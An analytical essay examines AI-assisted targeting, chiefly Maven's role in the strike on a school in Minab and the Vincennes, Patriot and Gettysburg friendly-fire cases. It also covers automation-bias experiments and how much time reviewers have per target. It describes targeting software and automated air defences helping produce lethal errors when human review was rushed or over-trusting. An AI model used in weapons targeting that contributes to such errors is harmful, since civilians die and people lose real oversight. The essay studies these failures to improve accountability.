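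The American government had the correct information, as it had before Belgrade. An intelligence analyst noticed the changes to the site in 2019 and recorded them, but in a system not connected to the main database that targeting staff rely on.

According to the officials, the administration's demand for an overwhelming first strike left little time to finalize the targets. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Minab site was still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility when staff entered it into Maven, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Preparing target lists had once taken staff hours, but Maven did much of the work in several minutes. Some people at Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials couldn't explain why those people expected this.

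Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90 percent, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site. Such reviews weren't required but had become routine in recent years. A review might not have caught the error.

Palantir denied that its software had caused the strike and said that nothing showed otherwise. It also said it was not responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. Its point about the data is fair, since the false classification was already in the government's records. But after the strike, the company added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with this work said the functions had already caught some anomalies.

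All of this rests on officials who spoke anonymously and gave limited detail about an unpublished report. People in an institution under investigation may want to spread the blame, although these officials blamed their own colleagues as well as the software. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that retired General David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is very likely right, but that doesn't establish what the person knew.

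Counts of the dead differ. In March, Baker gave between 175 and 180. In April, the prosecutor in Minab announced a final total of 156, which DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026) breaks down as 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157, and Bloomberg reported more than 150, including at least 123 children. In November, Iranian sources were again using a higher figure. The families' lawyers in Tehran gave 168, as did an Iranian broadcast summarized by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026). Washington hasn't confirmed any total.

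In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, an indiscriminate attack that killed civilians. It concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that this "went beyond negligence". A White House spokeswoman answered that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, and dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, which had received the mission's report.

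The Pentagon's own findings remain secret. In early March, Stewart and Ali, in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, reported that military investigators thought American forces were probably responsible. Hegseth then announced a formal investigation under a general from outside Central Command. By September, officials said it had been nearly complete for several months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold back the report until after the elections of 3 November, and that both houses of Congress had drafted provisions to force its release. On 26 November, O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reported that the Pentagon had still not released it.

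### Whether the AI mattered

Baker's narrower claim is that the language model was never the important part of Maven. One reason Baker gives is that the Pentagon signed a replacement contract with OpenAI within hours of breaking with Anthropic, and switching models is often a simple change of configuration. This is a weak reason, because a part can be easy to replace and still be important, like a car's tyres. A better reason is that the database entry is enough to explain how the school became a candidate for attack, even if no chatbot invented anything.

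Like Klare, the journalist Karen Hao gives Claude a larger part in the campaign. On Science Friday she cited newspaper reports that it had analysed intelligence and identified around 1,000 targets. If those reports are right, Claude may have helped put the Minab site on the first day's list, even though the false classification was much older. The officials' phrase about overreliance on the AI in Maven doesn't settle whether it did, since "the AI" could mean a language model, an image detector or the ranking of targets. Baker is probably right that Claude didn't mistake a school for a barracks, but Claude may have influenced how soon the site was struck.

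The broad claim is that "AI error" is the wrong description of Minab, because it suggests that a better algorithm could have prevented the strike and helps the people responsible avoid blame. A column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had already called the AI question important but also "something of a red herring", for much the same reason. Officials' later accounts to Bloomberg support the point about responsibility. People ordered the pace of the attack, cut the civilian-harm teams, and left the analyst's note where targeting staff wouldn't see it.

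The point about algorithms has held up less well. Better software might well have saved the school, even though the software in use didn't misclassify it. Baker notes that the school was on Google Maps and in Iranian business listings, and that nobody searched for it. A program can run such a search on every target in a list, and Palantir's additions to Maven are a step in that direction.

It's also possible for an old error to cause a strike while new software makes such strikes more common. Let N be the number of targets a staff processes, e the share of them with a wrong database entry, and c the share of those wrong entries that reviewers catch. If forces strike every target that passes review, the expected number of mistaken strikes is

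N × e × (1 − c).

Faster software doesn't change the share of database entries that are wrong. It can raise the number of targets processed, and it can raise or lower the share of wrong entries that staff catch. In a hypothetical case where one entry in a hundred is wrong, a staff that processes 200 targets a day and catches nine in ten wrong entries will cause one mistaken strike every five days. If it processes 1,000 a day and catches only half of the wrong entries, it will cause five a day. An inquiry could truthfully blame the database for every one of those strikes, but 24 out of 25 wouldn't have happened at the old pace with the old level of checking.

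The officials' account suggests how c might have fallen. Staff who believe that Maven flags stale intelligence have less reason to look for it themselves, and they will read the absence of a warning as a good sign. The software can do this harm even when it works as designed. In Belgrade each reviewer relied on the previous one, and at Minab some of the staff apparently relied on a program in the same way, although its maker says that finding flaws in the intelligence was never its responsibility.

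Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from unchallenged false assumptions. He said that AI that simply copies existing military tasks can speed up this type of error. His account matches Baker's on where the error starts, but in his account the software also contributes to what follows.

Minab alone can't show how large that part was. The order for a massive first blow raised N, and the staff cuts may have lowered c, and both were political decisions. But the administration might not have asked for so many targets so quickly without software that could process them.

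### Evidence that would separate the old error from the new software

The target's review history would help show whether Maven made a difference. Baker quotes a former senior defence official as saying that the building had been on a target list for years. If reviewers working by hand approved the entry several times after 2017, the older process was missing this error even with plenty of time, and Maven had little effect on whether anyone would catch it. If earlier reviewers had marked the site for another look and the hurried staff of February 2026 skipped that step, the new process did matter.

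Maven's records could reveal what the reviewers saw. The useful details would be whether the screen showed the date of the last intelligence update, how long each reviewer had the file open, and why the site was among the first day's recommendations.

An audit would have to cover more than the strikes that became scandals. The campaign had hit about 13,000 targets by the end of its first month. Investigators could take a random sample of these, including strikes the military counted as successes, and compare each database entry with imagery from before the attack. They would also need the targets that reviewers rejected, because they couldn't tell from the strikes alone how many wrong entries the staff caught. Comparing the result with an earlier campaign would show whether c had changed, though not why.

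An exercise could test the causes more directly. The organisers would plant outdated entries in a target list and give it to four groups of staff, two with Maven and two without. One group of each kind would have hours to check the list and the other would have minutes. If both hurried groups missed more entries, the pace was the cause. If both Maven groups missed more, including the one with hours, the software was making people less careful. If only the hurried group with Maven did badly, neither cause would have been enough by itself.

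Palantir could also quickly test Baker's point about better algorithms by running its new checks on the target list as it stood on 27 February 2026. If the checks flag the Minab entry, better software could have warned the staff in time. If they miss it because the 2019 note and the public listings are still outside the data that Maven searches, the fault lies in what the government connected to the system, as one would expect from Baker's account.

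## What the record of Aegis and Patriot shows about human supervision

Horowitz trusts trained crews to supervise air defences, but Bode doubts that they have much control. Most of the detailed evidence comes from a few accidents that military investigators reconstructed almost minute by minute. The most thorough reconstruction concerns the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. Fogarty (1988), in *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, could compare what Aegis measured with what the crew told their captain, because the ship's computers had recorded the radar data and many of the operators' button presses. Aegis showed the airliner climbing the whole way, but the crew reported that it was descending.

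### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

When the airliner took off, the ship was already fighting Iranian gunboats that had fired on its helicopter. One of the ship's guns jammed with a round in the chamber, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep its other gun pointed at the boats. The turn threw books and loose equipment off the desks in the room where the crew ran the air defence.

Flight 655 left 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The ship's identification supervisor checked the airline schedule and queried the aircraft by IFF. The aircraft replied in mode 3, which both civil and military aircraft use. About three minutes into the flight, the supervisor also saw a reply in mode 2, a military mode, with a code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.

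That reply probably came from another aircraft. The supervisor's IFF equipment displayed replies from one area at a time, and an operator had to move that area by hand. The area stayed on the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away from it. The weather was carrying radio signals unusually far that morning, so the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. Aegis never attached a mode 2 reply to the airliner's track.

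The supervisor announced a possible F-14 on the internal voice circuit, and another operator put the label "F-14" on the large screen. One officer jumped up and told the captain, Will Rogers, that it might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard. The ship radioed repeated warnings, but the airliner's pilots, busy with the climb and air traffic control, were probably not listening to the distress frequency. The warnings also didn't make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing.

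Rogers had meant to fire at 20 miles but waited because nobody had detected a fighter's radar. At about 15 miles, the tactical information coordinator, who passed on track data by voice, began reporting that the aircraft was losing height. Rogers's adviser on air defence repeated this to him without checking the console in front of them. "I had no reason to doubt them," the adviser testified. Rogers turned the firing key when the aircraft was about ten miles away, at nearly 13,000 feet and still climbing. He had known of it as a possible threat for three minutes and 40 seconds.

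Aegis gave the crew the aircraft's correct height, speed and course, but the crew had to decide what kind of aircraft it was. William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in his endorsement of the inquiry that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. Kahn and colleagues therefore overstate what Aegis did when they write that it identified the aircraft as civilian. Still, Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the ship's computer data alone.

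### Why the crew reported a descent

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain why the testimony differed from the tapes. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of what is happening unconsciously distort new information to fit. The coordinator was sure that the aircraft was an F-14, feared that the officers had forgotten about it during the gun battle, and was shouting by the end. Three others supported the report of a descent, though they may not have come to that conclusion independently.

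This explanation is plausible, but the main evidence for it is that nothing else seemed to fit. The medical team reached Bahrain after the hearings closed, and General George Crist, the head of Central Command, adopted their explanation because the coordinator's display must have shown a steady climb. The crew's memories were also unreliable. One man remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet when the missile hit, but Fogarty found that it passed that height 33 seconds later, as it fell.

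Another explanation is that the airliner's track number changed. Ships share tracks over a data link, and a track can be renumbered when two ships turn out to be following the same aircraft. *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024) recounts a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway in which the Vincennes first held the airliner as track 4474, and Aegis then switched it to 4131, the number that the frigate USS Sides was using. When someone on the Vincennes later asked about 4474, that number belonged to an American aircraft coming in to land on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman, so the answer described a descent.

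Fogarty concluded that no such mix-up had happened because no other aircraft had carried the number 4131. But the theory concerns the airliner's old number, 4474. Fogarty's own timeline shows an operator selecting that number for five seconds, a minute or two before the launch, when it belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away. That aircraft was flying at 448 knots, and the crew later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, although it had been about 380. The match could be chance, but it is also what we would expect if someone had read out the wrong aircraft's data. However, the coordinator remembered the number changing while the airliner was still more than 30 miles away. A mix-up would also explain one operator's wrong reading more easily than the coordinator's series of wrong reports.

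The third explanation concerns the displays. Each console showed a track's current height as a number, but the large screen that Rogers was watching couldn't show it. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to compare two readings. Matt Jaffe, who worked on Aegis in the 1970s for its developer, RCA, and had served on ships with earlier systems, told Ding he had argued for an indicator of how fast height was changing and ended up screaming at a boss about it. RCA left it out. Fogarty suggested a mistake that these displays would make easier. The coordinator may have read out the shrinking distance and others may have taken it for height, or the coordinator may have confused the two numbers on the screen.

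A better display would have made these mistakes less likely, but the adviser could have checked the correct figure and didn't. The explanations could also both be true. A confusing screen or an old track number could have caused the first wrong reading, and the crew's expectations could have kept them from questioning it.

Crist and Crowe disagreed about how much the reading mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that this one report settled the matter. He believed that even the F-14 label had changed little, because without it the aircraft would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile". It had left a military airfield during a battle, was heading for the ship, and wasn't answering. Both men were reviewing the conduct of their own forces, but Crowe's argument is serious. If it is right, an altitude indicator would have corrected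 the report but not saved the airliner, because the crew were treating an unknown aircraft as an enemy until it proved otherwise, and the pilots couldn't do that without hearing the ship's calls.

### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

The crew of the Vincennes misreported data that the Aegis system had measured correctly, whereas in the Patriot accidents of 2003 the software made the error and people failed to stop it.

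On 23 March a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. British investigators found that the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. According to New Lines Magazine's *Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI Systems*, the Tornado's transponder had failed to identify it as friendly, and the Patriot crew apparently had too little training and lacked a piece of equipment that might have prevented the mistake. Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed it with a missile, though nobody was hurt. About a week after that, a battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Ding counts 12 Patriot engagements in the war and describes the three incidents as a quarter of them, though in the second the F-16 fired, not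 the Patriot.

Several faults contributed to these incidents. Patriot's IFF had performed poorly in training exercises before the war, and pilots disliked flying near the batteries because the radars often locked on to them. The software could also mistake an aircraft for a radar-seeking missile aimed at the battery. Testers had found this fault, but the Army had neither corrected it nor told operators about it in training.

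The F/A-18 case involved false tracks that looked like ballistic missiles. Patriot radars could produce these "ghost tracks" when several of them stood close together and followed the same aircraft. The operator then saw the wrong label and had reason to think there was no time to question it, since Army guidance from 2002 warned crews that they would have very little time to make decisions about ballistic missiles. A crew that believes it is looking at an aircraft can wait for another sweep of the radar or call someone.

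Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the incidents Patriot was in its semi-automatic mode, and an operator confirmed an engagement against a track that the system had mislabelled. The operator could have saved the aircraft by withholding approval, but apparently had no reason to do so. The automatic mode, which was the Army's default, therefore does not explain all of the incidents.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It was "puzzled" that the IFF problem had never led to a proper fix, and it recommended more operator involvement and control. Ding doubts that this would have helped much in 2003, because even experienced operators would have had little time and little information to overrule the software. The Board and Ding can both be right, because more control is useful to an operator who has an independent source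 of information, which is one of Bode and Watts's conditions. The Army later required crews to get specific authorisation from the Air Force. This probably helped more than extra controls for the operator would have, since the Air Force knew better where friendly aircraft were.

### Two services with similar machines

Aegis and Patriot can run in very similar modes, but the Navy and the Army taught people to use them differently. Kahn and colleagues describe the Army as biased towards the system and the Navy as biased towards the human.

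Army doctrine made automatic engagement the normal way to fight with Patriot. Training consisted largely of rote drills rather than the practice in judgement that operators needed. Patriot also had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. Investigators described the resulting habits as reacting quickly, engaging early, and "trusting the system without question". On an Aegis ship, by contrast, several qualified sailors work on identifying a track, and they can identify it manually even when the ship is in an automatic mode. The Navy told sailors in its training material that they were responsible.

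Kahn and colleagues' main lesson is that both services nevertheless killed people they had not meant to attack. An organisation can reduce automation bias and still have fatal accidents, because a crew that isn't inclined to trust the machine may instead trust a colleague who is shouting, which is roughly what happened on the Vincennes.

The comparison can't show which policy is safer, because it rests on one Navy accident and three Army incidents, in different wars and against different threats. The Army expected ballistic missiles, which give a crew less time than most aircraft do, so its preference for automatic fire was partly a response to that threat. The Navy's scepticism isn't always a protection either. The 1991 manual that warned sailors about faulty IFF also told them to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct reply came. The manual dates from three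 years after the Vincennes accident, so it isn't evidence of how that crew had trained, but it shows that a service can distrust its equipment and still fire when in doubt.

### The Gettysburg and the Red Sea

A public investigation covers a more recent Navy case. On the night of 21 to 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had attacked the carrier group that night. Two airmen ejected before the first missile destroyed their jet. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

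Link 16, the network through which American ships and aircraft share their positions, had gone down for about three hours that evening, and IFF equipment in the group had been failing for weeks. The people on watch in the Gettysburg believed that both were working and that all the friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets appeared on their screens as "unknown". A crew that wrongly believes its IFF is working will probably treat a missing reply as a sign of an enemy, and is then worse off than a crew that knows it has no working IFF.

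Other things also went wrong. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the crew had reduced the main radar's coverage until shortly before the shots because the cruiser's helicopter was landing, and that the early-warning aircraft overhead had radar trouble. The cruiser was in charge of the carrier group's air defence, but it had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and took no part in planning the day's air strikes.

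The chance to intervene did little good either. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The ship had fired both missiles within about a minute of each other, so an order to stop had to come very quickly to help.

Investigators found that the Gettysburg's captain's decision was wrong, given all the information available, and "neither responsible nor prudent", whereas Fogarty had called Rogers's decision prudent. The Navy removed the Gettysburg's captain from command in January 2025. Its public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the accident to too little training together, a lack of "forceful backup" from the rest of the crew, and poor cohesion in the group. The summary leaves out the IFF and Link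 16 faults, so someone who read only the summary would think the accident was a human failure. But Navy officers told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the accident correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

The 2026 war with Iran added a case that is much less useful as evidence. Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on the third day of the war, and all six airmen survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defences and announced an investigation into the cause. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* noted that the statement did not specify whether a ground battery or another aircraft had fired. If a fighter pilot shot them down, the incident has no bearing on how crews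 supervise automated missile batteries.

### Where the failures began

Ding weighs three theories of how such accidents happen. According to normal accidents theory, some failures are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and affect one another quickly, because small faults combine faster than anyone can understand them. Requiring a person to approve the final step would therefore do little to prevent these failures. The theory of high-reliability organisations, which comes partly from studies of American aircraft carriers, is more optimistic. Under this theory, an organisation can manage dangerous technology if it learns from its failures, defers to experienced operators, and lets them depart from procedure when something looks wrong.

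Ding thinks both theories start too late, since they deal mainly with systems already in service. Ding traces accidents to the years when officials and contractors decide what the software will do and what its users will see. American military software typically followed a "waterfall" process, in which developers wrote the requirements, then designed, built and tested the system. Operators had little say until the end, when changes were expensive. Jaffe recalled that the Navy's review of the Aegis requirements amounted to one meeting of a few hours. The official report on the Vincennes refers to Captain Rogers more than 70 times and, by Ding's count, never mentions RCA.

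Some of the evidence for this view was gathered before the accident, so hindsight could not have influenced it. Congress's auditors interviewed people about Aegis between September 1987 and March 1988 and published their criticisms three weeks after the shootdown. They found that crews in the sea tests could work out roughly where the next threat would come from, when, and what type it would be. Passing such a test shows that a crew can shoot down a target it is expecting, but not whether it can recognise an airliner.

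John Hawley, an Army psychologist, regarded the way the Pentagon buys and develops systems as the biggest obstacle to safer Patriot performance in Iraq. He said of an early Patriot interface, "An insect could land on it even and change the settings." The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. After the 2003 accidents, the Army Research Laboratory began studying how alert Patriot operators were. It then widened the study to cover 20 years of the system's development, and concluded by warning against putting too much of the blame on the operators.

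Poor training is also part of this account. Hawley and a colleague, Anna Mares, traced the operators' apparent shortcomings to earlier decisions by software engineers, testers, trainers and unit commanders. Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher who said that a semi-automatic system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. Such a crew can refuse to fire but doesn't know when it should.

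Ding is more doubtful that experience would have saved the aircraft. The answer probably depends on the fault. Testers already knew that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft as radar-seeking missiles, so instructors could have taught crews this and given them a reason to hesitate. Training crews for ghost tracks is much harder if nobody has foreseen them.

If most American military software of the period came out of the same process, Ding's theory can't by itself explain why two Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft while others didn't. Ding offers one contrasting case, a flight-scheduling program that the Air Force built with constant feedback from users and used during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. It performed well when demand rose far beyond what its designers had planned for, and engineers repaired an outage within 12 hours. But Ding acknowledges that the operation lasted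 only 17 days, and scheduling transport aircraft is very different from deciding what to shoot down.

The Gettysburg accident happened in the year that Ding published, so it is a fair further test of the three theories, but it fits all of them and can't decide between them. Faults in the IFF, the data link and the early-warning aircraft's radar coincided on one night, which fits normal accidents theory. The crew had trained too little with the carrier group and nobody challenged the captain effectively, which are the kinds of weakness high-reliability theorists look for. The IFF trouble was also partly a software defect that other ships shared. People designing human supervision can still combine the theories' practical advice, which is to assume that faults will coincide, train crews on the known ones, and ask operators what they need to see before the display design is final.

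### Human approval as a safeguard

The captain of each cruiser decided to fire, and an operator confirmed the shot in some of the Patriot incidents. These cases refute the claim that a system is safe because a person has to approve its attacks. Approval failed because the person giving it had no information about the aircraft that was independent of the people or software already in error. Rogers had an adviser, a coordinator and several operators below him, but by the end they were mostly repeating one another, much as the reviewers did before the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

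The crew of another ship assessed the same aircraft more accurately in the same minutes. On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, two sailors took Flight 655 for an airliner carrying pilgrims, and the captain judged it no threat. He noted its height, its course past his ship, its lack of radar emissions, and what earlier flights had done. Fogarty's account suggests two cautions. The first is that the airliner was not flying straight at the Sides, which made calm judgement easier. The second is that a correct identification helps only if it reaches the person with the firing key. The sailors said they had told their tactical officer about the pilgrim flight, but the officer didn't recall hearing it.

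Fogarty also collected figures on ordinary days, which accident reports seldom contain. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf issued 150 radio challenges to aircraft. Of these, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners, although more than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the area. So crews could usually tell the two apart well enough to decide which to challenge. Even a challenge carries some risk. On 8 June an airliner near Dubai followed an American frigate's instruction to turn and nearly collided with another airliner. But deciding to challenge an aircraft is much easier than deciding to fire on it, and most of those crews were not fighting gunboats at the time.

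These accidents also do not include the opposite mistake, in which people hold their fire against a real threat. An Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark in May 1987, and Fogarty listed that attack among the influences on Rogers's decision. A rule that made crews slower to fire might protect airliners but leave ships more exposed to attack. Judging whether human approval is worth having would require knowing how often it prevents each kind of error and how often it causes one.

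A count of accidents can't show how often human supervision catches errors. Suppose that one navy's software wrongly marks ten friendly aircraft as hostile over a decade, and crews catch eight of the errors. Another navy's software makes only two such errors, and crews catch neither. Both navies shoot down two friendly aircraft, so their accident records look the same, even though human approval stopped most of the errors in the first navy and none in the second. A count of correct engagements would show how often crews fired when they should have, but a count of the times they rightly refused would also be needed.

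Exercises could produce both figures. Fogarty recommended that some target drones in live missile exercises fly like airliners, with the right IFF codes, close to others that simulate an attack. The organisers could record every drone that a crew wrongly shot at or let through, then repeat the exercise with the software firing on its own to see what difference the crew had made. The result would be meaningful only if the crews knew less about what was coming than they did in the old Aegis sea tests.

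## Whether operators' experience carries over to people who review target lists

Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University, argued in a 2025 piece for Perry World House that armed forces could manage the risks of AI better than companies do, because they control how their people train and work, and many have decades of practice with highly automated systems under pressure. But much of that practice comes from crews who watched for aircraft and missiles. An officer who approves target nominations does a different job, and the lessons carry over only where the causes of error are the same.

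### The two jobs

An air-defence operator usually judges one track in about a minute, believing that the aircraft or missile may be about to kill people nearby. A target reviewer judges a file that other people or programs have prepared. The reviewer is often far from the fighting and could spend an hour on the file, but may have hundreds more to review.

Operators of automated weapons and people who review target lists can both easily stop checking the system's output. When a system is right nearly every time, its users come to see checking as wasted effort, and they can't tell in advance which case it will get wrong. Breaking Defense reported that Hawley, the Army psychologist, wrote about a "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and full, reliable automation. An officer who approves Maven's recommendations also works in that middle ground.

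People can make this kind of error even when they aren't in danger. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a radiation-therapy machine that often stopped with a poorly explained error message. Its operators got used to pressing P to proceed, sometimes hundreds of times a day. When the machine really malfunctioned, one of them restarted it several times and unknowingly gave repeated overdoses. Target reviewers are probably more likely to form this habit than air defence crews, because they give far more approvals. Patriot crews fired about a dozen times during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, while one American targeting expert reported approving up to 80 targets an hour with Maven.

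Fear is mostly a factor in air defence. A crew that holds its fire against a real missile may die, which pushes it towards shooting, and the captain of the Vincennes knew what had happened to the Stark. An officer at headquarters has no such reason to approve a doubtful file but, unlike a Patriot crew, may be under pressure to supply enough targets. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting two days into the Gaza war. When the chief of staff said that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000. The chief of staff answered that the army didn't have 5,000 approved targets.

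Even a reviewer who reads every line of a file could approve the wrong target. The people who compiled the file wanted to support a nomination, so they may have left out reasons against it, and a confidently worded summary may rest on poor data. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

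### Two experiments on following a machine's advice

Two survey experiments measured automation bias directly, though with a task closer to air defence than to target review. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents looked at pictures of aircraft and used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether each belonged to their own country or an adversary. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had either ten or seven seconds to answer.

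Respondents first gave their own answer. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. They were told that the adviser was either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The advice was right or wrong at random.

Overall, respondents changed their answer 23 percent of the time after receiving advice. When the advice came from an AI, Horowitz and Kahn estimated the rate at 19 percent for respondents least familiar with the technology, 29 percent for those in the middle and 22 percent for the most familiar. They explain this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

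But changing an answer isn't always a mistake. The advice was right about half the time, and most respondents were bad at the task. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, they averaged 2.65 right out of five, and guessing would have given them 2.5. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking the advice. The curve is therefore good evidence about who listens to an AI but weaker evidence about who trusts it too much.

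*What is Human in Judgment?*, by Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin, deals with this problem better. In May 2025 they ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where respondents could work out the answer from the picture, and only in cases where the AI contradicted a respondent's first answer. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0 percent of these cases and the cadets in 3.9 percent.

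These percentages understate how often people followed the AI when it was wrong, because the total includes cases in which it was right. When the advice was wrong, the public followed it an estimated 18.2 percent of the time and the cadets 8.3 percent, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The cadets still did much better than the public, but they followed wrong advice about one time in twelve, rather than the one in twenty-five that the earlier percentages suggest.

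Both groups made the opposite mistake far more often. The cadets rejected correct advice 229 times and followed wrong advice 20 times. If those 20 cases were 8.3 percent of the wrong advice, the AI was wrong in about 240 of the 516 disagreements and right in about 275. By that rough calculation, the cadets rejected more than four-fifths of the correct advice, which is almost the opposite of rubber-stamping.

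Much of this may be because the respondents had already given an answer, and people tend to stick to answers they have given. An officer who opens a nomination in Maven generally sees the software's identification of the object before forming an independent view. The experiment is therefore better evidence about procedures in which people judge first than about target review as it usually works.

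The researchers think that military education may explain the cadets' advantage, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right and the public only 52 percent, so the cadets had better reason to trust their own judgment. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers controlled for practice scores. But respondents' background in AI didn't predict their errors in that analysis, which is some evidence against the idea that learning about AI protects people. In addition, the public took the survey in 2022, before chatbots became common, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, in return for a tiny amount of course credit.

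The cadets' results also count against an assumption in the earlier study, where Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to expect military personnel to do this task differently from the public. If young cadets differ this much, experienced targeting staff may differ again, in either direction.

Neither experiment included fatigue, rank or real consequences, and the typical cadet finished the survey in 12 minutes. An officer near the end of a long shift, holding a file that a general wants approved, has more reasons to give in. The experiments also couldn't measure errors of omission, which staff may have made before the Minab strike if they expected Maven to flag stale intelligence.

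The advice in the experiments was also much worse than advice from software that an armed force would keep using, which probably makes the results look too reassuring. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a research review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. A reviewer whose software has been right 200 times in a row is therefore at greater risk of accepting a wrong recommendation than a cadet whose adviser is wrong half the time.

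### Seconds per strike and time per review

Claims that review has become too fast often rest on dividing a period of time by the number of strikes in it. Summers calculated in War on the Rocks that a thousand strikes in 24 hours, the widely cited tempo of the Iran campaign, leaves about 86 seconds per targeting decision. The arithmetic is correct, but 86 seconds is the average interval between strikes across the whole force. Each decision can take longer than that if several are being made at once.

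To estimate the time for a review, one has to know how many people are reviewing. If R people each work H hours on N files, and each file needs k separate reviews, the average time per review is

R × H / (N × k).

Suppose 50 officers work 12 hours each and have a thousand files to review between them. If each file needs one review, they have 36 minutes for it. If three officers have to review every file, each has 12 minutes. Reviewers also spend time on nominations they reject, so there are more files than strikes. If they reject half, they have to read 2,000 files to produce a thousand strikes, and with three officers reviewing every file, each has six minutes.

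Even this average may not describe any actual target. Staff may have studied one building for weeks before the war and added another an hour before launch. The building in Minab had reportedly been on a target list for years, so neither 86 seconds nor 36 minutes measures how closely anyone had looked at it.

Baker's figure of 72 seconds per decision accounts for people working in parallel. But it is calculated from the Army's goal of a thousand decisions an hour rather than measured, and it assumes that all 20 people in the Maven cell spend all their time making decisions, with one person on each. Some of the decisions may also be about which unit should fire, after someone else has checked the target.

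The figure of 72 seconds depends mostly on staffing. At the same thousand decisions an hour, a staff of 200 would have 12 minutes for each decision. A staff of 2,000, the size in 2003, would have two hours, though many of those people were doing other work. The time falls to 72 seconds when a force uses the software to cut the staff and raise the output at the same time, not simply because the software gathers evidence faster.

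The average time between strikes can be a poor guide to how long people spend reviewing each target. Ben Daniel reports that the Israeli military said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war in Gaza, or about one every 200 seconds. That is less than half the rate on the first day of the Iran war, yet the best-known claim of cursory review, that reviewers spent 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked, comes from Gaza.

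### What Lavender's users and the Israeli military say

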